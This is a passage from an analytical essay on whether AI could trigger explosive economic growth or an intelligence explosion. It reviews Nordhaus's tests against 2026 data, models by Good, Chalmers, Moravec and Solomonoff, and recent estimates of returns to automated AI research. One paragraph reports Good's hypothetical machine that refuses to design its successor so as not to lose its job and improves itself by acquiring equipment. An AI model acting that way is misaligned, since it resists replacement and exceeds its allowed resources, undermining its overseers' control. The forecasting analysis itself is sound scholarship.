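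It also drops the capital-output ratio as a test because it is unclear whether the ratio should rise or fall. Firms may accumulate machines before automation does much for output, which raises the ratio, but each machine should eventually produce far more, which lowers it. Nordhaus's own equations support this objection, since output per unit of capital in the runaway phase is cA, which keeps rising. The ratio therefore falls unless statisticians count better machines as more capital.

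| Test | Result in the 2017 draft | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | Ambiguous | No regular estimates |
| Productivity growth | Negative | Faster than in the 2010s, but close to the post-war average |
| Capital's share of income | Positive, about a century away | Highest since at least 1947 |
| Capital-output ratio | Negative | Direction of the effect unclear |
| Information capital's share | Positive, more than a century away | Rising, with equipment back at early-2000s levels |
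| Mismeasurement | Negative | No regular estimates |

Output per hour in American nonfarm business rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. In the third quarter it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, but the bureau first estimated that rate at 3.6%, so a single quarter is weak evidence of a new trend. Productivity growth has recovered from an unusually slow period, and there is no sign yet that it is approaching 20% a year.

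Capital's share has risen further. In the third quarter of 2026, workers in the same sector received 52.7% of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. That leaves 47.3% for everything else. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that, for the whole economy, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half of all income. But if capital's share keeps rising by 0.47 points a year, it will reach 80% in about 2096, so the new figures barely change Nordhaus's date.

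Investment has changed much more. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. They argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. The spending is therefore good evidence that the companies expect AI to be extremely valuable, but not that it already is.

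As of July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated two of its indicators as strong evidence of an economic transformation: capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. It rated four others as mild evidence and six as neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

The strong ratings are less impressive than they sound. The lab rates an indicator as strong if it is in the top 5% of the range expected from its behaviour before 2020. But the lab assumes that any earlier trend stopped in 2010, so an indicator can earn a high rating just by continuing to rise as it did before. Capital's share has done that, and its rise began long before companies had AI systems that could do much work.

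One of the neutral indicators is more directly relevant to Nordhaus's mechanism. It is the share of spending on electronics that pays for capital instead of labour, counted across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be building machines without human workers, and the feedback loop in the model would be complete. The share is flat or falling slightly, despite enormous demand for AI chips.

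Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, is more optimistic than the lab's ratings. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that a "productivity revival" is under way and that a small group of heavy users complete tasks in hours instead of weeks. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* is sceptical, and reports that generative AI was used in only 5.7% of working hours in mid-2025.

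These observations are compatible, because if AI had doubled what people achieved in that 5.7% of hours, total output would have had a one-time rise of about 6%. Much more capable systems have come out since then, so the 2025 figure is probably out of date. But for growth to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep taking over more of the work or keep getting better at the work it already does.

### Would the tests give any warning?

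Nordhaus expects plenty of warning before nearly all income goes to capital, and this is true in his model. With an elasticity of 1.25, growth in the table reaches 7% about three decades before it passes 20%, and capital's share rises throughout. But this early warning depends on the model's assumptions that information capital improves at a steady 10% a year and that the elasticity never changes.

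If effective capital grew by 100% a year instead of 10%, the 32-fold rise that doubles the ratio of capital's income to labour's would take three and a half years instead of 35. By Epoch AI's figures, customers' quarterly purchases of AI computing power grew by more than 100% a year between 2023 and 2025. AI chips are still a small part of all capital, so this growth has had little effect on the national totals. If they became a large part while growing at close to that rate, a projection from the slow trends since 1960 would be useless.

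The elasticity could also change abruptly. Existing estimates come from a period when computers did some tasks and people had to do the rest. In Nordhaus's example of an aircraft crew, going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite, so the first step is a poor guide to the second. In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines and people complement each other across tasks, but a machine can fully replace a person within a task, and this replacement eventually dominates. A measured elasticity below one would therefore not rule out runaway growth later.

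New kinds of work could keep people employed, as they have in the past. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model an economy in which machines take over existing tasks while innovation creates new ones that people do better. Nordhaus replies that machines more intelligent than people would also do the automating, and could then take over new tasks faster than those tasks appear. We cannot determine whether they would from data collected before such machines exist.

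Official statistics would also show a very fast change too late. The first productivity estimate for a quarter comes out about five weeks after the quarter ends. If a new mode of growth doubled output every 9 to 16 days, the pace Hanson derived from earlier transitions, the economy would double two to four times in those five weeks.

So the objection is largely right, and a negative result is weak evidence about whether AI could cause a sudden acceleration in a few years. But it is still good evidence against the claim that the economic acceleration has already begun. It also has some value as a forecast. One participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?* argues that periods of fast or slow acceleration tend to persist, so the recent stagnation is a reason to add perhaps 20 to 40 years to forecasts based on longer history. The participant also thinks that Nordhaus's data cover a short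 period and that his model relies on strong assumptions, and adds that even a singularity a century away would be among the most important facts about the future.

Financial markets might give an earlier signal. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they demand higher interest rates before the growth arrives. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates (interest after inflation) as neutral in June 2026 and as mild evidence a month later. In his draft, Nordhaus has these rates falling to zero as growth explodes, but this conflicts with his own equation, in which each unit of capital produces more and more. The lab's prediction of rising rates fits the model better. But heavy borrowing by governments or to build data centres would also raise rates, so a modest rise does not show that investors expect explosive growth.

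## Good, Vinge and the intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, machines take over invention, starting with the design of better machines, whereas in Nordhaus's model they take over only production. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in a few sentences.

### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile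 enough to tell them how to control it.

The first step follows almost from the definition. If people built the machine, and it designs better machines than any person can, it should be able to design one better than itself. The later steps are less certain, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. The second machine is more intelligent than the first, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it can make an equally large improvement, or make it as quickly.

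Good paid more attention to whether anyone would build such a machine. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought that one costing about twice as much could be ultraintelligent. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had made a similar guess about costs across a wider range of intelligence. The hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One as intelligent as a human baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that.

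He also considered a machine that refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job, and said it could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope of an explosion would lie in specially bred geniuses, but he thought a ceiling was unlikely.

None of these premises is about the past rate of innovation. In 1962 Good defined "explosive" development as development far faster than any before it in science. That requires the pace of science to jump once the machines exist, but the jump could follow a century of acceleration, steady growth or decline.

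### Vinge's version and the question of dates

Vinge's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) doesn't depend on the acceleration of technology, though he calls that acceleration the central feature of the twentieth century. He argues that animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would bring another jump of the same kind. Progress would speed up because these minds would be a new kind of inventor, able to create still more intelligent ones. Vinge expected only a "glut of technical riches" if superhuman minds never arrived.

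*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes an argument of the same conditional form, that if AI can speed up research, it could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

Both Good and Vinge used trends to set dates. Good expected computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, and he thought successes by people working closely with machines would attract large grants. Muehlhauser (2016), who collected old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, records how Good's dates changed. In 1959 he expected a useful artificial brain in about 20 years, within a factor of one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 his guess was 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century, and in 1970 he put it at about 1994, give or take ten years.

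These misses are a reason to doubt Good's judgement of how hard and expensive the first machine would be to build, but they provide little evidence about what it would do.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on progress in computer hardware, which he called "amazingly steady", so even the date did not depend on progress speeding up. It also depended on an estimate of the brain's computing power, about which experts disagreed. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected that single neurons were so capable that the gap might be ten billionfold. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing the first gap takes 15 years and closing the second takes 50.

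Vinge also wrote that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. Performance has not leveled off, although computing costs have fallen more slowly since the 1990s.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out in explicit premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, distinguishes AI of at least human level, AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues that:

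1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. Each of his premises holds only if no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban gets in the way. He did not rely on hardware trends because he thought software was the bottleneck. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

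The second premise depends on whether the method people first use to build AI can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but couples cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Copying a brain neuron by neuron has the same limit, because a more exact copy is not more intelligent. Programs and learning algorithms, however, can nearly always be improved.

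The third premise, Good's explosion, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks opponents do best to attack this thesis. A 10% gain in one generation might lead to only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. The table compares this pattern with a constant gain and a slower decline.

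| Gains in successive generations | Intelligence after 10 generations (start = 1) | After 100 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.6 | about 14,000 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.33 | 1.67 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

In the last row, every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. In the middle row, improvement has no limit, but a hundredfold improvement, which Chalmers offers as one possible standard for superintelligence, would take about 60 billion billion generations. The argument therefore requires both endless improvement and gains that do not shrink too fast.

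The thesis concerns the size of each gain, not the time it takes. If every generation took a year and gained 10%, intelligence would grow exponentially at a constant 10% a year. To get infinity at a finite date, Chalmers adds a separate "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and to an early essay by Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work by its designers, who are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take four years in total. Each doubling requires the same amount of work, so the rate of innovation per year of thinking never changes.

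Chalmers's argument needs only that some ability, such as programming, helps create systems with more of the same ability, and that abilities people care about improve along with it. It does not need a single quantity called intelligence. He thinks the ability to do science is more likely to improve in this way than the ability to be happy.

### Moravec's equations

The roboticist Hans Moravec showed how little has to change for steady progress to become a singularity. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, uses W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers. Each addition to knowledge multiplies speed by a constant factor:

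V = e^W

If a constant number of people work unaided, they add knowledge at a steady rate:

dW/dt = 1, so V = e^t

This is ordinary exponential growth, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research instead, and add knowledge in proportion to their speed, then

dW/dt = V, so V = −1/t

Time t is negative before the singularity, and speed becomes infinite at t = 0. In the version Moravec considers most realistic, people keep working at their old pace while computers gradually overtake them:

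dW/dt = 1 + V, so V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

The table applies this last equation to a world in which human researchers alone would double computer speed every two years.

| Years before the singularity | Computers' contribution relative to people's | Growth rate of computer speed relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.001 times |
| 10 | 3% | 1.03 times |
| 6 | 14% | 1.14 times |
| 4 | 33% | 1.33 times |
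| 2 | 100% | 2 times |
| 1 | 240% | 3.4 times |

Ten years before the end, computers are improving only 3% faster than usual, which nobody could detect in the price data discussed earlier.

The equation for V is dV/dt = V with human researchers and dV/dt = V² with machines, so the exponent φ in the growth equation rises from 1 to 2. A unit of research effort adds the same percentage to computer speed in both cases. Only the amount of effort differs, because with machines it grows with the technology, as it does in Kremer's model with people instead of computers.

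Moravec soon decided that V = e^W was too optimistic. He had been thinking of independent innovations, such as a faster sorting method, a simpler processor design and a better type of circuit, each of which multiplies the benefit of the others. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. He found that much weaker assumptions, such as V = e^√W, still produce a singularity, but that V = W gives only an exponential. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, then V = W², which also produces a singularity.

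He did not try any relationship weaker than V = W. If V = √W, for example, knowledge grows roughly with the square of time and its growth rate falls towards zero, even if computers do nearly all the research. Replacing human researchers with machines is therefore not enough by itself to produce a singularity.

### Solomonoff's growing community

An earlier model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), includes money in the feedback loop. Solomonoff assumes that people have built a machine with roughly human ability in computer science and then keep buying copies. Training the first machine is expensive, but its memory can be copied cheaply into the next.

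Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation says that the community grows faster when money buys more computing. In the second, computing improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff sets A = (ln 2)/4, or 0.173, so that the original community doubles computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the two equations gives

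dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. With R = 1, a year's spending at the initial price would buy as many artificial researchers as there are human ones. Solomonoff gives times to infinity of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years for three levels of spending, and Sandberg repeats them. Direct integration of the equation gives slightly shorter times:

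| Spending, R | Time printed | Time by direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.4 years |

The small errors don't affect the argument. A hundredfold cut in spending delays the singularity by only 17 years. With R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double, but reaches ten times its original size by year 9.8 and a hundred times by year 10.9. At that point, computing power per dollar is doubling about every two weeks.

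Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, most likely because computing costs would stop falling exponentially, and expected a growth factor of at least 100 instead. To estimate a date, he assumed that the hardware for one human-level machine cost about $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 of them would cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity in about 2036. He later thought he had underestimated the cost of each machine but overestimated how many were needed, because minds that share one memory should cooperate far better than people who have to talk. In the research equation, this means he expected λ to be above one, whereas economists usually put it at or below one.

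The most questionable assumption is hidden in the second equation. Each researcher adds the same percentage to computing power forever, which means φ = 1. If ideas become harder to find, the second equation becomes

d(ln x)/dt = Ac / x^(1−φ)

and the community becomes infinite only if φ is above zero. With R = 0.1 and φ = 0.81, in line with the earlier estimate for chips, the singularity comes after 14.4 years instead of 11. With φ = −2.1, the earlier estimate for the whole American economy, it never comes. The first doubling of computing power takes nearly nine years instead of four, and by then its growth rate has fallen from 17% a year to about 5%, although the community has more than doubled.

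### The complexity brake and linear science

The best-known argument that φ is low came from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves. In 2011 they wrote in MIT Technology Review that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and their theories become more complicated. They called this the "complexity brake" and expected it to delay the singularity far beyond Kurzweil's date, because they thought nobody could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.

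That last claim has held up poorly, because developers have built very capable AI systems by training large neural networks without first working out how people think. Good expected something like this in 1965, when he suggested that a large artificial neural network could learn the meanings of words through reinforcement, much as a child does. The brake could still operate later, however, since each improvement to a complicated machine might be harder than the last even when machines do the work.

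The AI researcher François Chollet took up that possibility in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), arguing that science has advanced only linearly although its resources have grown exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900 and rose roughly tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he argues that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years, and perhaps slightly less. In his view, a field's founders make the easy, important discoveries, and their successors have to work much harder for less important ones.

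He illustrated this with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random difficulty, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each has 100 units of effort to spend on the best set of discoveries still available. On average, the first researcher adds 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

Chollet concludes that the impact of successive discoveries falls exponentially, and he builds his model of a self-improving AI on that result. In the model, each discovery makes the AI faster but is less important than the one before by a constant factor. The AI's total knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling, and its progress slows towards zero. Exponentially growing computing resources could keep progress linear, or speed it up if they grew fast enough.

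But a square-root law fits the three figures much better than an exponential fall. In an exponential fall, each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's impact, but the second achieves 39% as much as the first and the third achieves 79% as much as the second, so the figures do not fit that pattern. If total impact rises with the square root of the number of researchers, the second and third should add about 332 and 255 points, close to the 310 and 246 in the simulation. The same law follows if researchers take the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort first, and it holds for roughly the first 17 of the 50 researchers needed to exhaust the field.

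Under a square-root law, a tenfold rise in research effort still multiplies total impact by about 3.2, so exponentially growing resources produce exponential progress until the field is nearly exhausted. If an AI's research speed were proportional to the impact of its past discoveries, it would progress at a steady pace without extra hardware, neither exploding nor stagnating. Chollet admitted that he chose his random values because he had no data, and he later added a link to a 2018 article that he thought supplied some.

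His claim about linear science has respectable company. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, according to which the number of first-rate findings rises with the logarithm of total investment. Each further finding then requires a doubling of all the effort so far. This seems fatal to an intelligence explosion, but it depends on how much each finding speeds up the researchers. Suppose that machines do the research on fixed hardware and that the first finding takes a year:

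| Increase in research speed from each finding | Time taken by successive findings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1, 1.33, 1.78, 2.37, … | progress keeps slowing |
| 2 times | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | one finding a year, speed doubles yearly |
| 3 times | 1, 0.67, 0.44, 0.30, … | infinitely many findings within three years |

In the second row, the number of findings grows linearly while the machines' speed grows exponentially. This has never happened with human scientists, because discoveries in physics do not double the speed at which physicists think.

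### Yudkowsky on reinvestment

Yudkowsky's reply to arguments from history centres on this difference between people and machines. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) says the main unknown is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a mind can improve by using its abilities to make itself bigger, faster or better designed. Agriculture, science and computers all brought large returns, but people could not use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the basic algorithms of thought. An AI could, so he expects its growth to be far steeper than anything in human history.

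He describes three possibilities using k, the number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor eventually produces. If k is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". An AI that spends work w on itself might gain only log(w), and reinvesting that gain would add almost nothing. With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the successive returns are 4.61, 4.65 and 4.65. Millions of artificial von Neumanns would then achieve little more than one. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually raises economic growth as it becomes a larger part of a world economy that no single system dominates. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If k is well above one, an AI improves itself rapidly by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

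Yudkowsky supports the third case with evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution apparently did not need exponentially more effort for each substantial gain in intelligence. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. The evidence is also about natural selection, but engineers might run into difficulties in a different order.

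The point about reinvestment is stronger, but it establishes less than he wants. It shows that machines would have a feedback loop missing from human history, but not that each improvement would lead to more than one further improvement. Although people could not improve their brains, they did reinvest the proceeds of technology in more researchers and better instruments, and economists have measured how quickly the returns to research fell as they did so. Any self-improving AI would presumably face some version of the same decline.

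### Can history count for or against it?

Sandberg doubts that historical trends are evidence for or against an intelligence explosion because they are relevant only to a process already under way. Moravec's table supports him, since it shows the growth of computing still within 0.1% of its old trend two decades before the singularity. A smooth record is therefore no evidence of safety. An accelerating record would not prove much either, since population growth accelerated for centuries and then slowed.

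The first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky describes, shows how understanding a mechanism could help with forecasting. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in six-inch steps. Each time, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Anyone who had extrapolated from the earlier steps would have expected it to level off again. Fermi made the right prediction because he understood how neutrons multiplied in the pile, and he had calculated in advance how many layers of uranium it would need to sustain a chain reaction.

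Evidence on diminishing returns is more like Fermi's knowledge of the chain reaction than a chart of neutron levels. In two hypothetical worlds, technology has grown at 2% a year for a century, with λ = 1. Machines then replace the human researchers, and the number of machines rises in proportion to technology.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent φ | 0.8 | −1 |
| Past growth of technology | 2% a year | 2% a year |
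| Past growth in the number of researchers | 0.4% a year | 4% a year |
| Growth of technology once machines have doubled its level | 3.5% a year | 1% a year |

The two worlds have identical records of technological progress, but one is heading for an explosion and the other for a slowdown. We can tell them apart only by the number of researchers. So Sandberg is right about trends in the rate of change. Evidence on returns to research is an exception to his claim, though he may not have meant to exclude it.

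It is an imperfect exception, because economists have measured what happens when more people of ordinary ability do research, but not what happens when researchers become more intelligent. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of experience. If he is right, better minds can achieve things that more minds or faster minds cannot, and the measured returns to research could understate what an AI would gain by improving itself.

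The existing estimates also disagree on whether φ is above zero, the threshold in Solomonoff's model. It is well above zero for chips and well below zero for the whole economy. Neither estimate measures research on intelligence itself, which is the subject of Good's argument.

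## AI research that automates itself

Economists have recently tried to estimate the returns to AI research. Most study a narrow version of Good's argument, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Software here means training methods, data and anything else that gets more out of the same computing power. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect this feedback loop to start before two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which robots build more chip factories. The software loop has the shortest delays, since training a leading model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years.

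Better software can enlarge the research workforce even if nobody buys another chip. If a new version of an AI researcher does the same work with half the computing power, its developer can run twice as many copies. Research effort S then rises in proportion to software efficiency A. With S = A, the research equation gives

growth rate of A = δ A^(λ − (1 − φ))

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than 1 − φ. When φ is below one, this is the same as

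r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

The returns parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, one doubling of effort leads to 1.5 doublings of efficiency, which supply 1.5 more doublings of effort. If r is 0.75, each round of doublings is smaller than the last.

The table compares two cases that both have λ = 0.75 and start at one doubling a year. In the first, 1 − φ is 0.5, so r is 1.5. In the second, 1 − φ is 1, so r is 0.75.

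| Doublings of software efficiency | Years taken, r = 1.5 | Pace relative to the start | Years taken, r = 0.75 | Pace relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 times | 1.1 | 0.84 times |
| 5 | 3.3 | 2.4 times | 8 | 0.42 times |
| 10 | 4.8 | 5.7 times | 27 | 0.18 times |
| 20 | 5.6 | 32 times | 179 | 0.03 times |

After ten doublings of efficiency, progress is about 5.7 times faster in the first case and 5.7 times slower in the second. In the first case, efficiency becomes infinite after 5.8 years. Yet research productivity falls in both cases, because ten doublings mean 1,024 times as much research effort. It falls about 180-fold in the first case and 5,800-fold in the second.

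The earlier estimates correspond to an r of about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the whole American economy, so r for AI software could plausibly be above or below one.

Ord points out that this is a model of an "efficiency explosion", since the AI systems become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats it as a lower bound, because developers could also use the research to make the systems more intelligent. He also shows that a quantity can become infinite at a finite date only if the time each loop takes shrinks towards zero. In the table, the last ten doublings of the fast case take ten months. If each new model took at least three months to train, there would be only three or four generations in that time, and the smooth curve would no longer describe what happened.

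### Estimating r

If research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured effort by the number of papers published in a field. For efficiency, they used estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen.

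Their results appear below with three others, from a comparison in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs in 2024, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden started from computer vision in 2025. Tadepalli's own estimate concerns the cost of running AI models. Most of the ranges are 90% or 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
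|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cost of running AI, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies wholly above one, and its data are weak. A count of papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields. Language models rely on "residual connections", for example, which owe much to computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it might raise r. Most fields have only an average rate of progress, not a yearly record. Chess is the best-measured case, because programs have Elo ratings for every year, and it is also the one with a central estimate below one.

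Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort using OpenAI's inputs. The company's computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency improved threefold. If computing accounts for two thirds of research effort, these figures give an r of about 0.96. The difference between 0.96 and 1.89 comes entirely from how one measures research effort.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how fast an explosion could be. Their coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimates average λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01 across three fields, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster than today's within about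 a year and a half of full automation.

However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope the ratio is reliable even if its two parts are not, but the speed of an explosion also depends on the parts. With λ = 0.75 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration takes about two and a half years instead of one and a half, which is still very fast but would give governments an extra year to respond.

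### When computing power is the bottleneck

AI systems that do research need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore model research effort as a combination of labour and computing power for experiments. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, much as Nordhaus's model depended on the elasticity between workers and machines. The last column applies their conditions to the fast case above (λ = 0.75, φ = 0.5). For an elasticity of one, it assumes that computing accounts for two thirds of research effort.

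| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Above one | φ + λ > 1 | 1.25, speeds up |
| Exactly one | φ + λ × labour's share > 1 | 0.75, slows down |
| Below one | φ > 1 | 0.5, slows down |

If the elasticity is below one, AI labour cannot replace computing power. Extra researchers increasingly wait for experiments, and research effort approaches a ceiling set by the number of chips. Progress can then keep accelerating only if φ is above one, in which case a constant number of human researchers would also produce an explosion without any automation. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above one fairly implausible, and estimates of φ from other industries are also evidence against it.

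The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that computing and labor replace each other easily.

The second estimate counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As models grow, a useful experiment may have to grow too, so a company with ten times the computing power might be able to run no more experiments than before. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions. Better algorithms don't relieve this bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for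 experiments and for the final model by the same factor.

The two estimates use the same 27 observations but lead to opposite forecasts. The data on research computing are especially poor. Based on a single report about OpenAI, Whitfill and Wu assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs. The two figures may use different definitions, and a constant error in the ratio would not affect the results. But if the ratio changed as the companies grew, both results could be wrong.

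Ho and Whitfill assume the middle case, an elasticity of one. With computing's share at two thirds, every estimate of r falls to a third of its original value, and all the central estimates drop below one. Only two ranges still extend above one, to 1.2 for Davidson and Houlden's estimate and to 1.07 for language models.

A bottleneck might still allow a large temporary acceleration. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a standard formula in which the elasticity is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold. This cap assumes that labour and computing have equal weight, and it falls to twofold if the elasticity is 0.5. Epoch AI, whose objection the post quotes, says that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity.

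The bottleneck would ease if researchers could learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale were as informative as a full-scale one, a company could run a thousand times as many. But that would be a one-time gain. To keep progress accelerating, AI systems would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will perform.

### Efficiency and capability

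Another weakness of counting copies of an AI researcher is that it treats enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would together do better research than Radford.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, only some of which AI can do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. If AI gets better at a task it could already do, that counts as an efficiency gain.

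An explosion requires AI's capability and efficiency to both improve quickly. Suppose AI does 90% of the work almost instantly but people still have to do the rest. If the tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, moving every human researcher to the remaining 10% makes research at most ten times faster. If tasks can substitute for one another more easily, as Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370 times. Under either assumption, only greater capability can raise the limit. But if AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more work, and the population of automated researchers never grows.

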